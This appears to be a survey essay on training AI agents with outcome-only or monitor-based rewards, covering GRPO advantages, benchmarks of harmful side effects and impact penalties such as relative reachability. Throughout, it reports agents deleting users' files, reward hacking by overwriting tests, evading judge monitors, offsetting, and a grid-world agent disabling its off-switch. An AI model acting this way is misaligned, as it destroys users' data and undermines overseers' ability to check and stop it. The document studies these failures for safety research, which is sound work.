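# Judging side effects or outcomes when rewarding agentic language models

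## Agents, rewards and side effects

Developers now train language models to do work on a computer, such as editing files, running programs, filling in forms and sending payments. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the final result. A more elaborate one also depends on a separate evaluator, which inspects the model's actions and estimates what else they changed. The two rewards can differ when a model completes its task but damages something along the way, because a check of the final result may miss the damage.

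### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that acts on files, programs or services through tool calls, over many steps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works. The model reads the task and a description of each available tool, then writes a tool call, a structured request that might ask for the contents of a folder. A surrounding program called the harness carries out the request and returns the output to the model, which reads it and writes the next call. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task ends or the user stops it. One complete attempt, with all its actions and observations, is called a rollout.

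*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The agent receives a partial observation of the world's state and chooses an action. A tool call may change the state, while plain text leaves it unchanged. Earlier training of chat models had no such loop, because each episode ended after one response to one prompt. Since the agent observes only part of the state, it can cause side effects that it doesn't see. For example, it can delete a file it has never opened, and may then observe only that the command ran without error.

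### How a reward changes behaviour

REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of the family, raises the probability of actions that lead to high reward and lowers the probability of actions that lead to low reward. High has to mean high compared with something. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the comparison is with other attempts at the same task. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts, scores each one and subtracts the group's average:

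A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its group-relative advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it. If four rollouts out of sixteen succeed and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful rollouts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failed ones. With a single reward at the end, every step of a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless or harmful step in a successful rollout is reinforced along with the useful ones. If all sixteen rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the agent.

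The original GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training agents with sixteen rollouts per task, drops this division because it erases the size of the gap between good and bad rollouts. A lone success that beats the other fifteen by 1.0 and one that beats them by 0.1 both get an advantage of +3.75. This is a problem for any reward that includes a penalty, because the designer chose the penalty's size deliberately. Some implementations subtract the average reward of only the other rollouts, excluding the one being scored. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that this multiplies every advantage by the same constant (16/15 for a group of sixteen), so the two versions rank rollouts identically.

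### A full disk

Suppose an agent has to make a software build pass, and the build fails because the disk is full. The agent looks for something to delete. One folder holds a cache of files that the build tools can regenerate. A colleague's only copy of a dataset is stored next to it. Deleting the cache frees enough space for the build to pass, and the build test returns the same result if the agent deletes the dataset too.

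Deleting the dataset is a side effect, meaning a change the agent makes to the world that is neither part of the task nor needed to complete it. The rollout is a harmful success because the agent completes the task but also causes unintended harm.

The scenario is simple but realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that a harmless-sounding instruction such as "clean the folder" can involve commands that destroy data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports a developer's account of an agent that had to rebuild an old test environment without touching the working files. The environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point elsewhere on the disk. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. Some 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the live project.

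### Scoring the result, or the actions as well

An outcome-only reward depends only on the final result, such as whether hidden tests pass. In the full-disk example, it would be 1 if the build passes and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes one run of a program, and nobody has to read what the agent did.

A reward based on outcome checks can account for a side effect, provided that the designer foresaw it and wrote a condition for it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines the programs that grade agents in two well-known test suites, whose verdicts also serve as training rewards. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted older requests, but they do not count the new ones. An agent that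 bills one coworker twice therefore passes, and three published training methods that compute their rewards from these tests would give it the full reward. Adding one condition on the number of requests closed the gap.

A monitor-based reward depends at least partly on the verdict of a monitor, a separate evaluator that inspects the rollout's actions. Some monitors are rule checkers, which apply fixed conditions to states and actions. In WorkArena, which tests agents on office software in a browser, a script on the page raises a flag when the agent changes a form field outside the task, and the flag sets the reward to zero. Other monitors are judges, which are language models that read the rollout, or probes, which are small classifiers that read the agent model's internal activations. In the full-disk example, a rule checker might compare the list of files outside the cache before and after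 the run. A judge might read the delete command and the folder listing that preceded it, then assess whether the agent had any reason to think the dataset was replaceable. Either can be wrong, and a judge also uses computation on every rollout it reads.

Outcome-only and monitor-based rewards can be understood as two ends of a range, set by how much weight the monitor's verdict gets. With no weight on the verdict, the reward is outcome-only. If the verdict is the whole reward and the monitor looks only for damage, the best policy is to do nothing, since an idle agent causes no damage. This is a good reason to combine the two, and most proposals do so by adding a monitor term to the outcome term. For instance, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) keeps the task reward and applies a penalty when a probe or a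 judge flags the response.

The added term can also be a bonus. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while they were working. When it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. This bonus was used to train a commercial model, but it covers only one kind of damage, which OpenAI already knew about.

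### Side effects and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In the disk scenario, an agent would be reward hacking if it rewrote the build script to report success without building anything. If it instead deletes the dataset, the build does pass and the user gets what they wanted, but the dataset is lost.

The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI trained an agent. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

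The two failures also differ in who finds out. A user who receives a fake build will probably discover it when they try to run the software, but a colleague whose dataset has disappeared may not know that an agent had used the disk.

A check can reliably catch omitted or altered work but miss unrequested changes. Abrich edited correct runs by hand, either leaving out or spoiling part of the requested work or adding a change nobody had requested. None of the 261 runs with omitted or altered work wrongly passed. Six duplicate writes in AppWorld did pass. When the WorkArena check ran once after the form was submitted, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field also passed. Abrich designed the edits after reading the checks' source code, so these counts show where the checks have gaps but don't measure how often agents make the errors they miss.

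The distinction between side effects and reward hacks blurs once a monitor's verdict is part of the reward. If an agent still deletes the dataset but words its commands so that the judge raises no flag, it earns a high reward without showing the restraint the penalty was supposed to measure. The deletion is then both a side effect and a reward hack.

Most experiments on training with monitors study reward hacking, so any conclusions about side effects have to be inferred from them. In a typical example, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three settings: programming problems where the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests, medical conversations where it can go along with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, and short biographies that it can pad with invented facts. All three behaviors are reward hacks, and in each setting the model writes a response instead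 of making a long series of tool calls.

Some findings from such experiments should carry over to side effects, because rewarding a model for whatever gets past a flawed monitor creates the same pressure whether the monitor looks for faked tests or deleted files. But two differences call for caution. Side effects are harder to detect, because the harm from a deletion can depend on a fact outside the rollout, such as whether another copy exists, while an overwritten test function is visible in the model's output. The incentives also differ, since a hack earns the reward, whereas deleting the dataset gains the agent nothing once clearing the cache has freed enough space. Such a side effect may well be easier to train away, and the agent has less incentive to hide it.

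### From the cleaning robot to the shell

The pairing of the two problems goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Its running example is an office robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can subtract points for the vase, but nobody can list everything in a room that a robot might break. Amodei and colleagues argued that an objective that mentions one aspect of the world implicitly expresses indifference to the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Part of this idea is older, since writers of program specifications had long distinguished the changes a program must make from the "frame condition", which restricts everything else.

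Amodei and colleagues proposed adding a general penalty on impact to the task's objective, but acknowledged that impact is hard to define. Formal measures of it have since become a research subject of their own. They also noted that thorough rewards can be impractical. A detailed inspection of a cleaning robot's work would penalise a broken vase, but it takes too much effort to repeat for every training example. Designers therefore use approximations, such as checking whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which would miss the vase.

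In 2016 this problem was mostly studied in thought experiments and toy environments. The paper predicted that side effects would become more likely as environments grew more complex, and more serious as systems gained direct control over the world. Coding agents meet both conditions. Their harnesses usually provide a shell, a tool that runs arbitrary commands, and on a local machine those commands run with the user's privileges.

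Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. They analysed the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletion accounted for 39 percent of these, and 42 percent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where the reports gave enough detail to tell, 40 percent of the losses were permanent, and in 68 percent of cases the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People rarely post about sessions where nothing goes wrong, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs per task. They also are not evidence that the reward used in training caused the harm. The causes that Zhong and colleagues identified include badly quoted commands, instructions that had dropped out of the agent's memory, and agents doing more than the user asked.

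Tighter permissions would prevent some of the harm. In July 2026, users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. OpenAI's Tibot Sottiaux, quoted in Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, said this almost always happened when the agent had full access to the machine, with no sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files a program can reach) and no automatic review. But Zhong and colleagues point out that a sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. The agent with the full disk needs permission to delete files, and in a shared folder that permission can cover the dataset as well as the cache.

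## What outcome-only reward teaches about side effects

An outcome-only reward has no term for damage, but it can still change how much damage an agent does. The effect depends on whether damaging rollouts succeed more often than clean ones, less often, or about equally often.

### Indifference and selection

Suppose the agent with the full disk attempts its task four times. In one rollout it clears only the cache, in another it deletes the dataset, and the build passes both times. The other two rollouts repeat these choices, one each, but the build fails both times because of an unrelated error. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5.

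Training on the successful rollout that deleted the dataset makes the deletion more likely, along with the useful commands around it, while training on the failed rollout that deleted it makes the deletion less likely. These effects cancel out, so damaging and clean rollouts both have an average advantage of zero. Because the reward doesn't depend on whether the dataset survives, an agent that starts out careless will on average stay about as careless.

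This depends a good deal on luck, though. If only one rollout in sixteen succeeds, and it happens to be one that deleted the dataset, its advantage is about +0.94 and training reinforces the deletion at nearly full strength. Other groups of rollouts may discourage deletion, but if they don't, nothing in the reward corrects the drift. Once the agent passes every time, the reward stops changing its behavior, so it keeps whatever habits it has picked up.

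Now suppose that deletion helps. The dataset is large, so removing it frees enough space for the build to pass 80 percent of the time, while clearing only the cache works 50 percent of the time. If the agent makes both choices equally often, the average reward is 0.65. Damaging rollouts then average +0.15 and clean ones −0.15, so training favours damage even though nobody asked for it. More generally, let p be the share of rollouts that cause damage, s_D the success rate of damaging rollouts, and s_C the success rate of clean ones. Then, apart from a correction that is small in large groups:

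average advantage of damaging rollouts = (1 − p)(s_D − s_C)

average advantage of clean rollouts = −p(s_D − s_C)

Whether training reinforces or discourages the deletion depends only on the sign of s_D − s_C. The severity of the damage doesn't enter the calculation, so deleting an irreplaceable dataset counts the same as deleting a stray temporary file. Training can also strongly reinforce rare damage. If only 5 percent of rollouts delete the dataset and the success rates are as before, each deletion gets an average advantage of +0.285. But if the agent never tries the deletion during training, the reward can't reinforce it.

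Under these formulas, an outcome-only reward can also discourage harmful side effects. If the agent deletes source code that the build needs, the build fails, s_D is lower than s_C, and the reward trains the agent not to delete the code, even without a monitor.

### How often agents succeed harmfully

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized. A program extracts every change the agent made and replays them from the starting state to check the goal. It then removes the authorized changes and counts the rest as unauthorized side effects, except for marking a handled email as read. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software timeout. Four of the eleven models tested also added a comment to a linked support ticket,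 which a check of the goal alone would miss.

Across 2,211 runs, one for each model and task, 15.2 percent included an unauthorized side effect. Among runs that met the goal, the figure was 12.8 percent, but that includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward Alice's email about a plan when she has sent two with the same subject. The agent is supposed to ask before changing anything, so these tasks have no goal conditions, and the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1 percent) had unauthorized side effects, which is the better estimate of how often the tested models finished a clearly specified task and also changed something they shouldn't have.

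Success rates were also a poor indicator of restraint. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1 percent, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. Whether a change counts as unauthorized is debatable in some cases. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the program 72 times.

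Coding agents have produced much higher rates on tasks designed to produce them. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from 200 ordinary shell tasks. One language model made small changes to each instruction, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for a specific harm that might follow. Another model then attempted the task. The researchers kept the new version as a candidate if this second model passed the original task test and also caused the harm. Otherwise, the first model could revise its proposal, making up to five proposals in all. The search produced 1,046 candidates, and the researchers selected the best 150 using judge models' scores.

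One instruction asks for a script that appends a second file to a first and renumbers the lines. The added sentence requires that running the script again not append the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file after the merge. The first file came out correctly, but the user had not asked for any change to the second.

Chen and colleagues then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average the agents passed the task test in 95.1 percent of runs, but 58.2 percent of runs were harmful successes and only 37.0 percent were successes without the designated harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of harmful success, at 50.7 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest, at 72.0 percent. These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because every task had already led a weaker agent into harm. Human reviewers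 found only 84 percent of a sample of 25 tasks valid. The tests also undercount harm, because each checks for only one harm in the final state and would miss, for example, file permissions that the agent loosened and later restored.

Both benchmarks record success and damage separately, so we can estimate s_D and s_C from their published rates. The table lists these estimates next to the two disk examples.

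| Rollouts | Damaging ones that succeed | Clean ones that succeed | What an outcome-only reward would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disk, deletion makes no difference | 50% | 50% | Neither, on average |
| Full disk, deletion helps | 80% | 50% | Damage |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unambiguous tasks | 41% | 90% | Clean work |
| Chen and colleagues | 96% | 94% | Almost neither |

On SABench's unambiguous tasks, damage was correlated with failure. Often the two are probably the same event. For example, an agent that replies to the wrong email makes an unauthorized change and also fails to send the reply the user wanted. An outcome-only reward would discourage that mistake, but not an extra comment on a support ticket that the test doesn't detect. Training might therefore reduce the total number of side effects while leaving the undetected ones.

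Chen and colleagues' tasks look much more like the indifferent case, partly because they kept only tasks on which an agent could succeed while causing the harm. Neither row measures what training would do, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task and these figures pool different tasks and models. Hard tasks may produce both more failures and more stray changes, which would exaggerate the gap on SABench.

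In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful behaviour in agents that operate a desktop computer. They began with 66 harmless tasks and 361 slightly altered instructions, each paired with a harm that might plausibly result. A language model then used reports of what the agent had done to reword each instruction up to ten times, stopping if the agent caused harm. In one case, a user wanted a restricted account for remote login, and the agent enabled password login for the whole system.

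The search found a dangerous wording for up to 72.5 percent of operating-system instructions with Claude 4.5 Haiku as the agent. The researchers limited this part of the study to tasks whose original wording produced no harm in repeated runs. With Claude 4.5 Opus, tested on a smaller sample, the search succeeded for 85.0 percent of operating-system instructions and 86.7 percent of those involving several applications. These figures measure how often a persistent search can find a dangerous wording, so the chance that an ordinary request causes harm is probably far lower. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5 percent of the harms they checked.

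Some of the dangerous wordings also worked on agents they had not been developed against. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 percent of the instructions caused harm at least once. The study counts harm whether or not the agent completed the task, so it can't be used to compare s_D with s_C. But vague instructions, such as loosely worded requests to clean up, can lead an agent to cause damage that it doesn't cause under the original wording. A training set of precise instructions might never expose that weakness, whatever the reward.

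None of these benchmarks shows that outcome-only reward caused the behaviour. They test finished models whose developers may have combined several kinds of training. OpenAI's bonus for preserving user edits also shows that a commercial model's reward can cover some side effects. To isolate the cause, a researcher would have to train copies of the same model that differ only in their reward.

### When caution lowers the score

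Some evidence suggests that an agent can lose reward by being careful. *Task Success Is Not Enough* used 115 of its tasks to test an instruction to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organization or changing an item the user hadn't named. With the instruction, GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorized side effects fell from 18.3 to 5.2 percent, but its goal rate fell from 95.7 to 79.1 percent. The other two models showed a similar pattern.

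If a trainer took equal numbers of GPT-5.4's attempts with and without this instruction and scored them on the goal alone, the cautious attempts would average about −0.08 and the others +0.08, so outcome-only training would tend to remove the caution. Part of the loss comes from the test itself, which has no simulated user to answer the agent's question, so asking ends the attempt even when the user would have said yes. A training environment with a user who replies should reduce the penalty for asking.

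Some precautions lower the goal rate less. Requiring the agent to list its intended changes before making any lowered Qwen 3.5 Plus's side-effect rate from 24.3 to 13.0 percent, while its goal rate fell only from 97.4 to 95.7 percent. For the other two models, the drop in side effects was too small to distinguish from chance. Even for Qwen 3.5 Plus, an outcome-only reward would give the agent no reason to keep this precaution, because it slightly lowers the goal rate.

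A reward for speed can have the same effect. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) uses small grid worlds in which the agent loses one point per step. In one, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. If the agent pushes the box straight ahead, the box gets stuck in a corner, but the agent arrives sooner and scores 45 points. If it goes around to push the box sideways, it scores 43. A pass-or-fail reward would treat the two routes equally because both reach the goal, but a reward that also counts steps favours the irreversible push. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify this two-point gap.

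In Gallego's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash planned routes while following a short set of written rules. After every three attempts, the model reviewed the results and rewrote the rules. Only the rules carried over to the next round, and the experiment did not train model weights. In one version, the model saw its reward and a one-bit warning whenever an action was dangerous, while in another it saw only the reward. A score hidden from the model measured how well it had done once safety was included.

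With the warnings, Claude typically learned to go around the box and reached a hidden score of 43. With the reward alone, it usually kept pushing the box into the corner and scored 35. One of the rules it wrote in that case was "Never move away from the goal's direction." A version with fixed rules and no reflection scored 38, so reflecting on reward alone mostly failed to correct behaviour that was already unsafe.

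Claude's behaviour clearly got worse in one world, a racetrack where the safe direction is clockwise. Its hidden score started at 20, the best possible, and fell to −10 after two rounds of reflection on reward alone. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5. Claude's new strategy was worse by both measures, so this is weak evidence that pursuing the visible reward made it unsafe. The result also varied between runs, and at least one kept the safe score.

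In another world, where damage lowered the chance of success, reward alone was enough to make the agent safe. An item on the direct route was worth five points but scrambled most of the agent's later moves, which usually ruined the attempt. Claude learned to avoid the item within one round, and its hidden score rose from −4 to 44.

Gallego's conclusion that reflection on reward alone "actively degrades safety" is too broad for these results. The comparison is also flawed because the version without warnings always received the message "No safety warnings", even after a dangerous action, so the model was given false reassurance as well as less information. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can notice a hazard through reward alone when the hazard lowers its reward, and may well overlook one that doesn't.

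### Evidence from training

Direct comparisons of rewards are less common than tests of finished models. *RLVP* (2026) found that outcome-only training produced agents that solved their tasks but, in nearly every episode, broke rules that had no effect on the outcome.

Reinforcement learning can also teach actions that the task doesn't need. In controlled experiments on question answering and mathematics, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents could learn to choose a tool from a superficial cue in the prompt instead of working out whether they needed it. The habit largely disappeared when the correlation between the cue and the type of task fell below about 80 percent, but it could become more likely as the agent got better at using the tool. A test that checks only the final answer can miss an unnecessary search as well as a far more harmful side effect, such as a deleted dataset.

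Outcome-only training can improve an agent's actions where mistakes affect the answer. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained models that could crop and enlarge parts of an image, with a reward based only on whether the final answer was correct. Training reduced the harm from tool calls that spoiled answers the models could have got right without them. It was less reliable at teaching the models to use the tool to fix answers they would otherwise have got wrong. The training discouraged harmful calls because each spoiled answer lowered the reward, but it would not have discouraged harm that left the answer unaffected.

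Rewarding one kind of bad behaviour may also affect others. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models in an environment that allowed reward hacking, then tested them for other kinds of misaligned behaviour. Across four or five training runs per condition, models that learned to hack the reward scored worse on these tests. Making the environment harder to hack reduced the effect. So did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits the hack so that the model doesn't learn to treat it as forbidden.

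A third approach failed. The researchers first trained models on synthetic documents meant to implant a belief that would keep the hacking from spreading to other behaviour. Tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but learning to hack still made their other behaviour worse.

This gives developers a reason to care about faulty tests beyond the tasks those tests grade, but it doesn't show that reinforcing side effects has the same consequence. Learning to fake a test result teaches a model to cheat, whereas learning to delete a neighbouring folder may only teach it to be careless. Whether carelessness spreads in the same way probably depends on whether the model recognises that the user wouldn't want the damage.

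### The case for outcome-only reward

Outcome-only reward is cheaper because no judge has to read the rollouts. A test also gives the same final state the same score every time, whereas Chen and colleagues point out that changing a judge model or its prompt can change the verdict. But their benchmark shows that programs can test for side effects too. Its harm tests run on the final state, as the task tests do, so a developer could add similar checks to the reward at little extra running cost. Anticipating the harms takes more work, because each test covers one specific harm on one specific task, and finding those harms took repeated attempts by several models. The lower cost is therefore a reason not to have a judge read every rollout, but it doesn't justify leaving damage unpenalized when a simple program can detect it.

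An agent also can't change the result of a well-built test by describing its work persuasively, but it might convince a judge that reads its explanation. People may agree more easily on whether a build passed than on whether an extra change was acceptable. On SABench, the human reviewers had no clear majority on about a quarter of the changes they judged, which suggests that a reward based on side effects would rely on some disputed labels.

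Still, this argument depends heavily on the test being well built, and even a perfectly consistent test can leave out part of what the user wanted. SABench's goal check counted ambiguous tasks as successful whatever the agent did. That causes little trouble in the benchmark, which reports unauthorized changes separately, but using the goal check alone as a reward would encourage agents to guess. Abrich's duplicate payment request exploited a similar gap.

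Another argument for outcome-only reward is that it leaves the agent free to find solutions an evaluator would not have foreseen. A judge with a fixed idea of how to do the task could penalize a better method because it looks strange. Even a strict rule about side effects can punish legitimate work. In the SABench review, a majority of the annotators judged that 6 of the 58 changes the program flagged were authorized, so penalizing every flagged change would have been a mistake about one time in ten.

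*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a training recipe that rewards complete success and scores the process mainly to rank failed attempts by how close they came. The agent can therefore learn from its failures while keeping much of its freedom to choose how to succeed. But ranking failures doesn't distinguish a success without harmful side effects from one that caused damage.

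An agent can also be free to choose its method without being free to cause damage. A rule that protects files outside the cache still leaves it many ways to get the build to pass. The argument for freedom of method is stronger against monitors that judge each step for style or efficiency than against monitors that check what changed. The agent may use that freedom to find a clever repair that nobody expected, or to delete a folder that nobody thought to protect.

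The remaining argument for outcome-only reward is that it doesn't directly train the agent to evade a monitor. If the monitor's verdict never affects the reward, the agent earns nothing by avoiding detection. The developer can then use the monitor to measure how often training produces damage, with less reason to fear that the agent has learned to get past it. This is probably the best reason to keep at least some monitors out of training. The protection is incomplete because outcome reward can still change how readable an agent's reasoning is, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may work less well as a result.

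Suppose a developer keeps the monitor out of the reward and finds that 5 percent of successful rollouts delete files they shouldn't. The outcome-only reward will not lower that figure unless those deletions make success less likely. The developer could restrict the agent's permissions, improve the outcome test, or discard the flagged rollouts before the next round of training. Discarding them would bring the monitor's judgments back into training, because the only damaging rollouts left to reinforce would be those the monitor missed.

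## How impact is defined and measured

A developer who wants to penalize damaging rollouts, or only to count them, needs a measure of what the agent changed. Any such measure starts from a reference state, the state of the world against which the monitor compares the actual one. The monitor must then weigh the differences, because running almost any program alters log entries, timestamps and temporary files that nobody cares about. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the resulting reward in a form that comes to

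task reward − λ · d(actual state, reference state)

Here d measures the size of the difference, and the penalty weight λ sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of that difference. The main proposals for d date from 2018 to 2020 and were tested in simulated worlds far simpler than a computer's file system.

### Choosing the reference state

Measuring impact against the starting state, the obvious reference, can give an agent a reason to prevent or undo changes it did not cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, using a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it, while the agent has to reach a nearby goal. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state cannot be restored, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt.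 The agent learned to do this under two of the three penalties they tested. Similarly, a colleague on a shared computer might save a new file while an agent is working. A comparison with the starting state would count that file as the agent's impact, and the agent could lower its penalty by deleting it.

A second option is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent no longer gains by interfering. But some tasks exist to prevent what would otherwise happen. In another test world, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as impact for the rest of the episode. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent learned to save the vase, collect the reward and then put the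 vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

An agent that undoes the tested result fails an outcome test run at the end of a rollout, but it could still pass after undoing wanted consequences that the test doesn't cover. Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a failed backup job back on, and the test checks only the job's setting. The job then writes backup files that wouldn't exist if the agent had done nothing, so deleting them would lower the agent's measured impact.

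To prevent offsetting, *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third reference, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. The weakness is that the reference includes everything the agent has already done.

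*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. It opens the front door, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break if it did nothing, so a penalty measured against doing nothing doesn't increase if it leaves the door open. Predicting the broken vase when the agent opens the door doesn't solve the problem, because the agent is penalized at that moment whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Similarly, an agent that suspends a nightly backup to save disk space might be penalized for suspending it and then have no reason to resume it.

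The 2018 paper found that the third reference worked best across its test worlds, but the 2020 paper recommended returning to the second. Lindner and colleagues argue that neither is satisfactory, because the second encourages both desirable and undesirable offsetting and the third encourages neither. Closing the door is desirable, because opening it was only a means to the task, but putting the vase back on the belt is undesirable, because it defeats the task's purpose.

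Doing nothing can also be dangerous. An agent driving on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage when measured against the third reference. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the reference should be a safe policy. The 2020 paper disagrees, arguing that the reference only has to represent what happens by default, because the agent didn't cause those outcomes. This is convincing only if the comparison begins before the agent has acted. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may cause damage, but it created that situation.

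### Weighing the difference

The simplest measure of difference is a count. Suppose the cache on the full disk takes up 40 gigabytes and the dataset 10, and the build needs only 5. A penalty on deleted bytes is four times as large for the cache as for the dataset, so it pushes the agent towards deleting the dataset.

A penalty for making the reference state unreachable would get this case right, since the build tools can regenerate the cache but nobody can regenerate the dataset. However, it charges the same maximum amount for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task itself requires an irreversible step, the agent has nothing more to lose by causing further damage. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this:

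d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(reach(s′_t, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0)

Here s_t is the actual state at step t, and s′_t is the reference state. The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all |S| possible states. reach(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals the expected value of γ^N under the best available policy, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the agent can never get from x to y, reach(x, y) is 0. The max(…, 0) sets the contribution of states that have become easier to reach to 0, so d is the average loss of reachability.

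In the disk example, suppose there are four states, which record only whether the cache exists and whether the dataset exists. The agent can delete either folder or regenerate the cache in one step. From the reference state, where both folders exist, it can reach all four states. It can still reach all four after deleting the cache, but after deleting the dataset it can't reach the two states that contain it. With γ = 1, which ignores how long a change takes, the average loss of reachability is 0 for deleting the cache and 2/4 for deleting the dataset. With γ = 0.99, deleting the cache also receives a small penalty because regenerating it takes a step.

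| Measure | Deleting the cache | Deleting the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Gigabytes deleted | 40 | 10 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.498 |

If the agent could fetch another copy of the dataset in one step, the two penalties would be equal. The formula depends on whether the agent can do this, which the monitor has to determine separately.

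Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of goals. In its later form, the reward for taking action a in state s is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is the average change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. The 2019 version divided by the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅) instead of by n, so that the penalty wouldn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

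If one of two auxiliary goals is to analyse the dataset, deleting the dataset reduces that goal's value to zero, while deleting the cache only delays a future build by a few steps. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer cares about, because damage tends to affect many goals at once. In one small grid world, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

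Taking the absolute value penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when someone is about to switch the agent off. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty that counts only losses doesn't discourage it. In a comparison, the full method avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five grid worlds, while a version that counted only losses disabled the off-switch. According to the 2018 paper on relative reachability, the drawback is that penalizing every change can keep the agent from making improvements people want.

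The 2020 paper justifies these measures more clearly, arguing that side effects matter because someone may later want a different task done in the same place. Its method rewards the agent for keeping future tasks achievable, counting only tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had done nothing. Computing this reward exactly was feasible only in very small worlds, and the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, which has far fewer states than a file system. An agent trained with a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

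### The SafeLife experiments

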